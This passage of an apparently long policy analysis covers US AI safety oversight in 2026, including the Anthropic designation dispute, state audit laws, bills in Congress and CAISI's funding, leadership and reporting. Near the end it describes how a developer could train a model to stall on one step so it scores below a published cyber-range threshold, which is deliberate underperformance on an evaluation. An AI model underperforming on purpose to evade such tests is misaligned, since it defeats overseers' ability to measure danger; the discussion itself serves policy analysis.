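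Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions.

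Requests for rehearing rarely succeed, but Morse expects a rehearing because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, contractors should treat the designation as an active requirement, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

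### Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026, three months after the designation, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI. It turned the Pentagon's position in the Anthropic dispute into a general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs officials to end certain contracts "for default or for convenience". The government terminates a contract for default when the supplier has failed to perform, and the supplier may then owe it money. It can terminate for convenience even if the supplier is not at fault.

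The clause applies to companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policy. The clause gave officials 90 days to act, until 3 September, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Officials can grant waivers of up to a year but must report them to the president's science and national security advisers. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads the clause as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

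On that reading, Memorandum 11 would do little about a dangerous release. If Heron's developer let the Pentagon use the model however it liked, it could sell Heron to the public with weak safeguards and keep its defence contracts. A more careful company that refused some military uses could lose its contracts. The memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI systems, so officials could probably stop buying a model that behaved erratically. That would protect the government as a user of the model, but it wouldn't protect hospitals that someone might attack with it.

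The Pentagon would do more for public safety if it bought AI models only from developers that give CAISI a month to test each new model before its general release.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Its inquiry into AI companies became public on 30 September 2026, one day after technology leaders signed the White House accord on self-regulation (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The inquiry had begun earlier in the year and covered OpenAI, Anthropic and the outside evaluator METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026).

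In mid-October the FTC sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It demanded documents about recent safety incidents, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. A subpoena compels a company to hand over information but doesn't accuse it of breaking the law.

The FTC is better placed to punish a false claim than to judge a model. Suppose Heron's developer advertised that independent experts had found the model safe for hospitals, when they had warned that it could break into hospital networks. The FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive and use the experts' test report as evidence. If the developer made no safety claims, the agency would have to show that the release itself was unfair to consumers, which is harder. In either case, it would probably act months after the launch.

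The FTC's subpoenas may be more useful than its penalties. CAISI sees only what companies agree to show it, but the FTC can demand records that a company would rather not share, including internal test results and messages about whether to delay a launch.

### Whether threats bring cooperation or silence

These powers make it harder in practice for a developer to decline the voluntary review. Two weeks after the export directive, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In its 30 June announcement, Anthropic also offered to give designated officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It offered to assign staff to work beside the government's testers, provide computing power and report serious jailbreaks quickly.

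A supporter of the voluntary system could reasonably say that it should work this way, with officials asking and companies agreeing because they know officials have other options. Without those options, the review would depend on the companies' goodwill.

The June case supports this view less than it first appears to. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and had let them attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and some of its offers continued that work. This cooperation didn't protect it from the directive, so a company in the same position might conclude that cooperating brings little benefit.

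The threat of a shutdown may also discourage companies from reporting weaknesses. Suppose, using invented figures, that an 18-day shutdown of Heron would cost its developer $90 million. The developer finds a weakness that nobody else knows about, and thinks that reporting it would carry a 20% risk of a shutdown, for an expected cost of $18 million. Staying silent has a lower expected cost, $9 million, because the developer sees only a 10% chance that someone else will report the weakness and cause the same shutdown.

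Officials could make reporting the cheaper choice in two ways. If they treated self-reported weaknesses leniently and cut the risk of a shutdown to 5%, reporting would cost an expected $4.5 million. They could also punish concealment. With a penalty *P* for hiding the weakness, reporting would be cheaper if 0.1 × ($90 million + *P*) were more than $18 million, so *P* would have to exceed $90 million. Leniency is easier to arrange, because a penalty that large would need a clear legal basis.

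The developer might also fix the weakness and tell nobody. That would protect Heron's customers, but other developers with the same weakness would get no warning.

This problem is worse because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which sent the directive. A developer that shows CAISI a weakness in its safeguards is also showing it to the department that can stop its foreign sales. There is no public evidence that the department used CAISI's findings against Anthropic, and Anthropic traces the directive to Amazon's research. A cautious lawyer would still raise the risk with a client. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies in the June order's review may face more searching questions about their training data and red-teaming results, and the lawyer would have the same worry about those answers.

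The FTC's interest in METR could have a similar effect on outside testers. The agency may want METR's records only as evidence about the companies. Even so, a small non-profit that has to pay lawyers to answer investigators may write its next report more cautiously or turn down work on serious incidents.

The evidence suggests that threats can get officials early access to a model, because a company can't easily hide a refusal. Threats are much less effective at making companies candid, because officials may never learn what a company left out. The cooperation of summer 2026 may therefore have been less impressive than it looks, since the public saw the companies' promises but would not have seen any omissions. Companies did still publicly disclose safety incidents during the year, which is evidence against the worst fear, that threats would silence them altogether.

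Officials could reduce the damage from such directives by explaining them. Just Security suggests that Commerce state publicly what threat it was addressing, what a company must do to remove that threat, and whether other models could face similar restrictions. Developers would then have less reason to fear that reporting any weakness might lead to a shutdown.

### Anthropic's case for a power to block releases

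Anthropic argued that the government should have more direct power over the company's products than it does now. In its statement of 12 June, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that the directive was none of these. At the end of the month, it called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

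Anthropic also proposed a scale for deciding when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it gives a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily other people could find the technique. A shared scale would help, since neither the company nor the government had one in June. But by Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 weakness would score low on the first measure. Because the company's own case looks minor on the scale it is proposing, someone without a product to sell should set the final version.

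A statute could allow a quick order and still require reasons for it. For example, Congress could let the Commerce secretary suspend Heron for ten days if the secretary gave written reasons. CAISI would use that time to test whether Heron gives attackers anything they can't already get from models on sale. The suspension would end on the tenth day unless the secretary persuaded a judge to extend it, presenting classified evidence in private if necessary. Under that rule, the suspension of Fable 5 would have ended on 22 June unless a judge had extended it.

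Under such a law, ten days off the market could ruin a small company even if its model then passed the tests, and an administration could still punish a critic with a series of short suspensions. Requiring officials to compare the model with others on sale would help prevent this abuse, because they would have to explain why they had suspended one company's model and not similar ones. Congress is considering bills on testing before release, but until one becomes law, Commerce may have no alternative to private, one-off directives like the one it sent in June, according to Just Security.

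## State laws, bills in Congress and company pledges on outside audits

Congress has not required anyone to check frontier models before release. In Illinois, a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 will require the largest AI developers to hire independent auditors to check their companies every year, starting in 2028. California and New York already had safety and reporting laws, but Illinois is the first state to require an audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Several companies have also promised to let outsiders check their work.

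An outside check can therefore come about in three ways, which work very differently:

| | Illinois law | Federal law in 2026 | Company pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | An auditor the developer hires | CAISI or the NSA, if the developer agrees | An auditor or evaluator the company hires |
| What they check | Whether the developer follows the law and its own safety plan | What the model can do | The company's controls and safety practices |
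| Who pays | The developer | Mainly taxpayers | The company |
| What is published | A summary and a redacted report | No legal duty to publish | No legal duty to publish |
| What follows a failure | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Nothing automatic | No legal penalty |

### Auditing a safety plan and testing a model

The Illinois law requires the auditor to check whether the developer has complied with one section of the law, but not to test a model. That section requires the developer, among other things, to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley, describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is true of the company's conduct, but the public still depends on the company for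 information about what the model can do.

Suppose Heron's developer promises in its plan to test Heron on a cyber range ten times before release, and to add filters if Heron finishes it at least three times. An auditor who reads the test logs could discover that staff ran only four attempts, or that executives raised the threshold to five after Heron finished four times. CAISI would probably miss both, because it would run its own attempts and might never see the developer's records.

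If the staff run all ten attempts, Heron finishes twice, and the company launches it without extra filters, the auditor can accurately report full compliance. But Heron could still be dangerous if the staff gave it too few tokens, because CAISI might get eight successes out of ten from the same model with more tokens.

An audit of this kind also gives companies a reason to promise little. Illinois can fine a large developer for breaking its own plan, and a promise to do "appropriate cyber testing" is much harder to break than a promise to run ten attempts. The plan must cover ten topics, including risk thresholds and the use of outside assessors, but the law largely lets the company decide what to promise on each. Publishing the plan helps a little, because customers and journalists can see how vague it is. A final version of NIST's AI 800-1 would help more, because developers have to explain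 how they incorporate national standards.

### What Illinois auditors will see

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with $200 million in revenue that trains an equally capable model has to publish some basic information about it but doesn't need an auditor.

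The plan has to deal with risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

Unlike the June order's category, this list covers biological risks as well as hacking. But the state law's coverage of hacking is narrow. If a criminal directs Heron through each step of an attack on a hospital, the attack might not count, because the criminal is arguably providing human oversight.

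The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking.

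The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Those officials can ask to see the report, but the developer can still keep its redactions. This looks like a mistake in the law, because even though the developer has to justify each redaction, the attorney general can't easily tell whether it hides a trade secret or a violation.

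Only the attorney general can sue for the fines. The first fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. A bad report doesn't take a model off the market, and it may come long after release. If the developer released Heron in February and the auditor reported in December, customers would have had the model for ten months.

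The law does cover a company's internal use of its own models, which a review before release can miss. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and the company writes them itself.

### California and New York

The three states' laws have a common design. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. California has since passed two more laws, which regulate auditors:

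| Law | Main dates | Outside check | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | None required | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | In force 1 January 2027 | None required | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Annual audit | 72 hours |
| California SB 813 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Voluntary, by organisations the state designates | None |
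| California AB 1405 | Registry due by 1 January 2029 | Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one | None |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report with each new frontier model. The report must disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", according to AGORA's copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so falsely claiming an outside test could violate it.

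Under SB 813, California will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one, according to the bill text on the legislative tracker GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026). The benefit of hiring one is modest. If a hospital sued Heron's developer over an attack, the court could consider an audit done to a recognised standard, but the audit wouldn't decide the case.

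An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish both minimum standards and advanced safety standards, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Under the final law, an existing agency writes the criteria for designating organisations, and working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies help identify standards. In the press release *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation. That is true only of the voluntary scheme, because Illinois had enacted compulsory audits two months earlier.

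AB 1405 concerns the auditors' honesty. From 2029, auditors must register before selling or conducting an audit of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Under the rules reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor can't assess its own earlier work for a client, and a former employee of the client who was responsible for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before working on it. The audit report must describe any gaps in access and anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess. This disclosure rule is useful, but the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

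An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids them only from seeking or accepting a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply for one as soon as it ends. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

The registry could be expensive, even though California doesn't require frontier developers to buy outside audits. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimates that the July 2025 version of the bill could cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

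New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form on 27 March 2026, gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must file disclosure statements every two years and share the cost of the office, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The office may consider further reporting and publication requirements, so it could ask for more detail about tests without new legislation, though that is much less than a power to test models. The attorney general enforces the act and private citizens can't sue under it, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

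### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that the order doesn't itself preempt, or override, any state law. A challenge requires a court case or further action by an agency, and the article advised companies to assume that the California and New York laws would still apply. Congress could override the states by statute, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

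The case for a single national law is reasonable. A developer that discovers a serious incident has 15 days to report it in California but only 72 hours in Illinois. If more states pass their own versions, lawyers will spend time on differences that don't make anyone safer. Illinois accepted this argument within the state by barring cities from regulating frontier models.

The burden looks manageable for now because the three laws have so much in common that a company could build its procedures around the strictest requirement and meet most of the others. Illinois also lets a developer comply by following a federal law or guidance document that the state has designated, if the federal rules are substantially equivalent to the state's and include independent audits. No federal law meets that condition. If Congress overrode the state laws without passing one that does, the only legal requirement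 for an outside audit would disappear before the first audit took place.

Such a move might also be unpopular with state politicians in both parties. The Illinois bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

### Bills in Congress

Proposals in Congress differ in what they would test and how much they would require. In July the Congressional Research Service cited the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356, as an example of a bill that would mandate evaluations before deployment. As its title suggests, the bill focuses on civil rights rather than hacking. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would address frontier models directly, through transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing. In July it was still a discussion draft, which backers circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

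The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a September 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes closer to mandatory testing. As introduced, it would require developers of advanced models to take part in an Energy Department evaluation programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that didn't. Even this bill would not set a minimum score.

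Other draft bills would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, but none had passed by May. A statute would make it harder for a Commerce secretary to abolish the centre or change its purpose, but it wouldn't let CAISI demand a model unless Congress added that power.

As of December 2026, federal law still did not require AI models to be tested before release. Any bill this Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

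Senator Maggie Hassan will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress. On 18 November she called for legislation on AI safety and said that one of the committee's first hearings would examine AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk (2026). She was responding to covert tests in which federal investigators got past the safeguards of four popular chatbots. Her committee oversees CISA, but the Senate Commerce Committee oversees NIST, which includes CAISI. A testing law would also have to pass the House. It would then need the signature of the president, whose own order rules out mandatory licensing, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

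### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It does include Meta, which was the last major American developer without a CAISI agreement that summer.

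The accord resembles the rules American law has imposed on listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Those companies' executives certify internal controls, an outside firm audits the accounts, and a board committee oversees the auditor. But an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison, and a national oversight board inspects the audit firms, whereas a company that broke the accord would risk only embarrassment and the president's disapproval.

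Almost six weeks after the signing, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Officials and the companies have since agreed on a first milestone of 31 December, so it is too early to tell whether the companies will keep their promises.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised to accept embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and committed Anthropic to it. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

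Placing evaluators inside companies would address the late timing of both government tests and audits. CAISI typically tests a model shortly before launch, and the Illinois auditor may arrive months afterward. An evaluator already working inside the company could see a model during training, watch how staff use it internally and hear about a worrying result the same week.

So far there is much more evidence of the pledges than of evaluations carried out under them. In November the Associated Press described both chief executives as promoting independent evaluation firms, but it reported no completed evaluation under either pledge. It also noted that the companies can limit the evaluators' access and drop their evaluations. American bank regulators also station examiners inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiner. Without a similar rule, an evaluator at Heron's developer would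 know that a harsh report could lead the company to end the evaluations.

Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing has if companies hire their own evaluators. It has a role partly because government specialists can bring classified knowledge to a test. They also don't depend on the company for funding, although they currently need its permission to test.

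### Mandatory or voluntary testing

Voluntary testing is quick to set up. The agencies finished the June order's framework in about two months, while the Illinois law's audit requirement takes effect nearly 18 months after signing. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold between the law's signing and the start of the audit requirement (2 to the power of 17.9/4.7).

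To keep rules from going out of date before they apply, a legislature can require developers to submit to a test and let experts choose the tasks, as the June order did for its classified benchmark. Illinois instead required companies to follow plans that they have to review every year.

Delay is a more serious objection. CAISI's 40 or so evaluations averaged about two a month. If a law required it to test every new frontier model and major upgrade, and developers submitted five a month, the queue would grow by three a month. After six months, 18 models would be waiting, which would take about nine months to clear at two a month. Congress could let developers launch after 30 days whether or not CAISI had finished, but then some models would reach the public untested. Because an annual audit like the one in Illinois doesn't hold up launches, it can't prevent a bad one.

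The best argument for keeping tests voluntary is that testers learn more about a model when the people who built it help. Engineers who want a useful answer will supply a version without safeguards, suggest better prompts and mention strange results they have seen recently. If the law forced the company to take part, its lawyers might hand over only what the statute listed. Congress could put the version without safeguards on that list, but it can't make engineers want to help.

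Supporters of a mandatory rule have the stronger argument on coverage, because a developer that is short of money and has cut its safety team can stay out of a voluntary scheme. Voluntary schemes also depend on who is in office. Even the Biden administration's compulsory reporting requirement ended in a single day because it rested on an executive order, which is much easier to remove than a statute.

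Capture, in which developers gain influence over those who check them, is a danger whether the checks are voluntary or compulsory. When testing is voluntary, a tester may soften its report to be invited back. Illinois requires an audit, but the developer chooses the auditor and can pick a friendlier one the next year. Illinois and New York already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running their laws. The states could use the same fees to pay for audits and assign the auditors themselves, which would remove much of the pressure to please developers. A mandatory federal test carries a different risk, because an administration could use it against a company it disliked, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that fear hard to dismiss.

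A limited federal duty would keep most of the advantages of voluntary testing. Congress could require every developer above a set threshold to give CAISI a version of each major new model without safeguards 30 days before release. The developer could then launch the model regardless of the test results. The deadline would limit the delay, CAISI could change its tests as models improved, and officials could not punish a critic by withholding a licence. Developers such as Heron's could no longer avoid the test by declining to volunteer. But CAISI would need enough staff to test all those models within 30 days, and enough independence to report what it found.

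## Whether the government's testers have the means and the independence

A law requiring developers to hand over every new model would achieve little if CAISI could not examine the models properly or report what it found. To do both, a tester needs skilled staff, computing power, deep access to the models, freedom to publish bad results, and a mandate that officials can't easily change. CAISI is strongest on access, since five major developers have agreements with it and developers often supply versions without safeguards, although any of them could stop. It is much weaker on money, leadership and freedom to publish.

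### A budget of $10 million

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over roughly the same period, the number of developers with announced access agreements grew from two to five.

The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The two funding ratios are compatible because Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. The loan is being spent over two years and brings CAISI's funding this year to about $15 million. Both ratios imply that UK AISI has roughly $80–90 million a year.

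Skilled people cost far more than most tests. Ten attempts at UK AISI's 32-step cyber range cost about $850 with Claude Opus 4.6. If each specialist costs the government $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, CAISI's $10 million would cover 40 people and nothing else. Those 40 would also have to write guidelines, negotiate agreements and study Chinese models.

Larger tests need much more computing power, and CAISI has less of it than the companies whose models it tests. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, made this point to Gold in May and suggested that the new partnerships could bring CAISI more resources. Anthropic offered computing power in June. But testers who rely on Heron's developer for computing time may have to ask it for more just when a test starts to go badly for the company.

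Recruiting is also difficult. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to serve "tours of duty" in government. That would bring in people who know how frontier models work, but many of them would have worked for the companies they were testing and might hope to return.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year, but FedScoop reports that he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew the exact figure. Transformer instead attributes the smaller sum to a House rule that capped it at $20 million. Even if the bill passed, Congress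 would have to provide the money in a separate spending law. The $20 million would be about a quarter of UK AISI's budget.

Transformer reported that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about CAISI's skill, because companies decide what goes into a system card and some of CAISI's findings may be confidential. People in Washington think highly of CAISI's technical staff, who include Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI.

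### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. The White House asked him to resign four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

They had a legitimate concern, since Burns would have supervised tests of models from Anthropic, his former employer, and from its competitors. But they could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic, and CAISI already employed Christiano, who came from OpenAI. Some officials thought the real cause was the administration's feud with Anthropic.

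Chris Fall, who had held senior posts in the Energy Department, took over about a week later and resigned in July. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), a Commerce official said everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

An acting director can keep the tests running, but he will find it harder to promise recruits that the work will still exist in two years, or to insist on publishing a result that a cabinet member dislikes. Raman also has to manage the rest of NIST, so CAISI has had no full-time leader to defend it since July.

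### The end of CAISI's public reports

In June, about a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. CAISI continued to test models internally. The fullest account, a Wall Street Journal story available in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

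The White House had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some officials saw the halt in publication as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. They were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI defended CAISI in talks with the administration and publicly called for giving it more resources and responsibilities.

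The halt was only partial at first. In July CAISI (2026) published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and UK AISI and CAISI published their joint report on Kimi K3. The restriction seems to have applied mainly to American models. But even the reports on Chinese models became narrower. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, cited press reports that CAISI no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda. The administration had asked for such findings in its own Action Plan.

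By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press. The agencies finished the testing framework in August, so the reason officials reportedly gave in June no longer explains the halt, at least for the framework.

Publishing only the results for foreign models is arguably worse than publishing nothing. Suppose CAISI finds that a common jailbreak works on both Heron and a Chinese competitor, but publishes only the Chinese result. Even though the report is accurate, a hospital that reads it could reasonably but mistakenly conclude that Heron is safer.

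Members of both parties objected. On 26 June Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He supported a larger role for the NSA but argued that published findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Khanna asked Lutnick to explain, by 1 September, the halt, the changes of director and the missing announcement. In November the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

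### Reporting to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a report by The Information that CNA summarised. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI formally remains in the Commerce Department.

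Critics worry that White House officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but the lack of a published rule on who may edit or delay a report is a problem in itself. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has also coordinated the administration's AI policy since October, so it is unclear who would make the final decision on a finding.

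CAISI has never been fully independent. It belongs to a department led by a secretary whom the president can fire, and that secretary, Lutnick, used CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek to declare that American AI dominates. Even so, the new arrangement adds to the pressure on testers, because it puts them under officials who also negotiate with the companies and promote the industry.

There is a good case for moving the testers closer to the White House. CAISI appears to have tested Fable 5 only days before the government forced it off the market in June, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. Yet CAISI had little influence on what followed, according to Transformer. Advisers with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, mattered more. If testers discovered that Heron could shut down hospitals, they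 would want to reach those advisers the same day. The June memorandum on national security also leaves CAISI out of its section on AI threats, so the centre can't count on being included in every meeting.

British experience suggests that a testing body can be close to political leaders and still be open about its findings. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute publishes its test results.

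CAISI's closeness to the White House might also bring it money. Kratsios told Congress in July that CAISI could use more, but in November the Associated Press still reported its annual budget as $10 million. Congress normally sets agency budgets a year at a time, so it is too early to say that the strategy has failed.

CAISI could get most of the benefit at less risk by sending each finished report to the White House and the responsible committees of Congress on the same day. Officials could act on it immediately but couldn't change the findings without Congress noticing.

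A statute would make such a rule harder to abandon, but officials could still fail to follow it. The Pentagon's independent office for testing weapons must by law publish its annual reports online. In 2026 it moved them behind a login that requires a Defense Department card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Defense Secretary Hegseth had already ordered cuts that reduced the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%. A law protecting CAISI would need funding and a Congress willing to enforce it.

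### The request to test before the British

In September 2026 the White House, through Cairncross's office, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request with three models that the companies launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

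The administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A senior official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* describes a letter in which UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both accounts could be true if American agencies tested Astra first.

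Anthropic had also not given UK AISI its restricted Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of US organisations. This limits British testers more than a delay would, because they can examine the customer version of a delayed model once it is on general sale, but they can't examine a model that is never sold to them.

The request was defensible, because each additional organisation with access to a model is another place it could be stolen from, and the US government has an interest in fixing its own systems first. The British government played down the effect and said it continued to work closely with Washington. According to the Telegraph, the administration later dropped the request. The episode still showed how much UK AISI's access depends on Washington, since the leading models it tests come from American companies.

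A second tester is useful because it may find weaknesses that the first misses. Suppose each tester has a 60% chance of finding a particular weakness in Heron. If their results are independent, the chance that both miss it is 16% (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 40% for one tester alone. The benefit is smaller if they use similar methods, but the two institutes' methods differed in at least one way when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. CAISI used public jailbreaks, while UK AISI also used private ones.

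How much British testing helps also depends on when it starts. If American testers had Heron from 1 March to 31 March and UK AISI started when they finished, UK AISI would have 30 days before the public launch on 30 April. It could find a weakness in time for the developer to fix it before the launch, although the trusted partners would already have the model. If the developer skipped the partner stage and launched on 31 March, UK AISI would start on launch day, and customers would be exposed to any weakness that only UK AISI could find.

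The public would also lose a source of information, because UK AISI can't publish results for a model it hasn't tested. It has become the main government source of published test results on American models, since CAISI doesn't publish any.

### What secrecy protects

People who argue about secrecy often treat a test result as one piece of information, but it has several parts, and publishing them carries different risks:

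| Information | Risk of publishing it | Cost of keeping it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and answers | Developers train models on them | Outside experts can't find broken tasks |
| Attacks and jailbreaks that worked | Criminals copy them before anyone fixes the weakness | Other developers can't check for the same weakness |
| The threshold | Developers aim just below it | Nobody outside can judge whether it is sensible |
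| Scores, model version and test conditions | Thieves and rivals learn which model is strongest | Buyers can't compare models, and Congress can't follow the trend |

Secrecy is easiest to defend for the first two. Suppose officials published a cyber range and announced that any model finishing it three times in ten attempts counts as dangerous. Heron's developer could train the model to get stuck at one step. Heron might then finish the range once in ten attempts instead of six times, though its ability to attack a real hospital had hardly changed.

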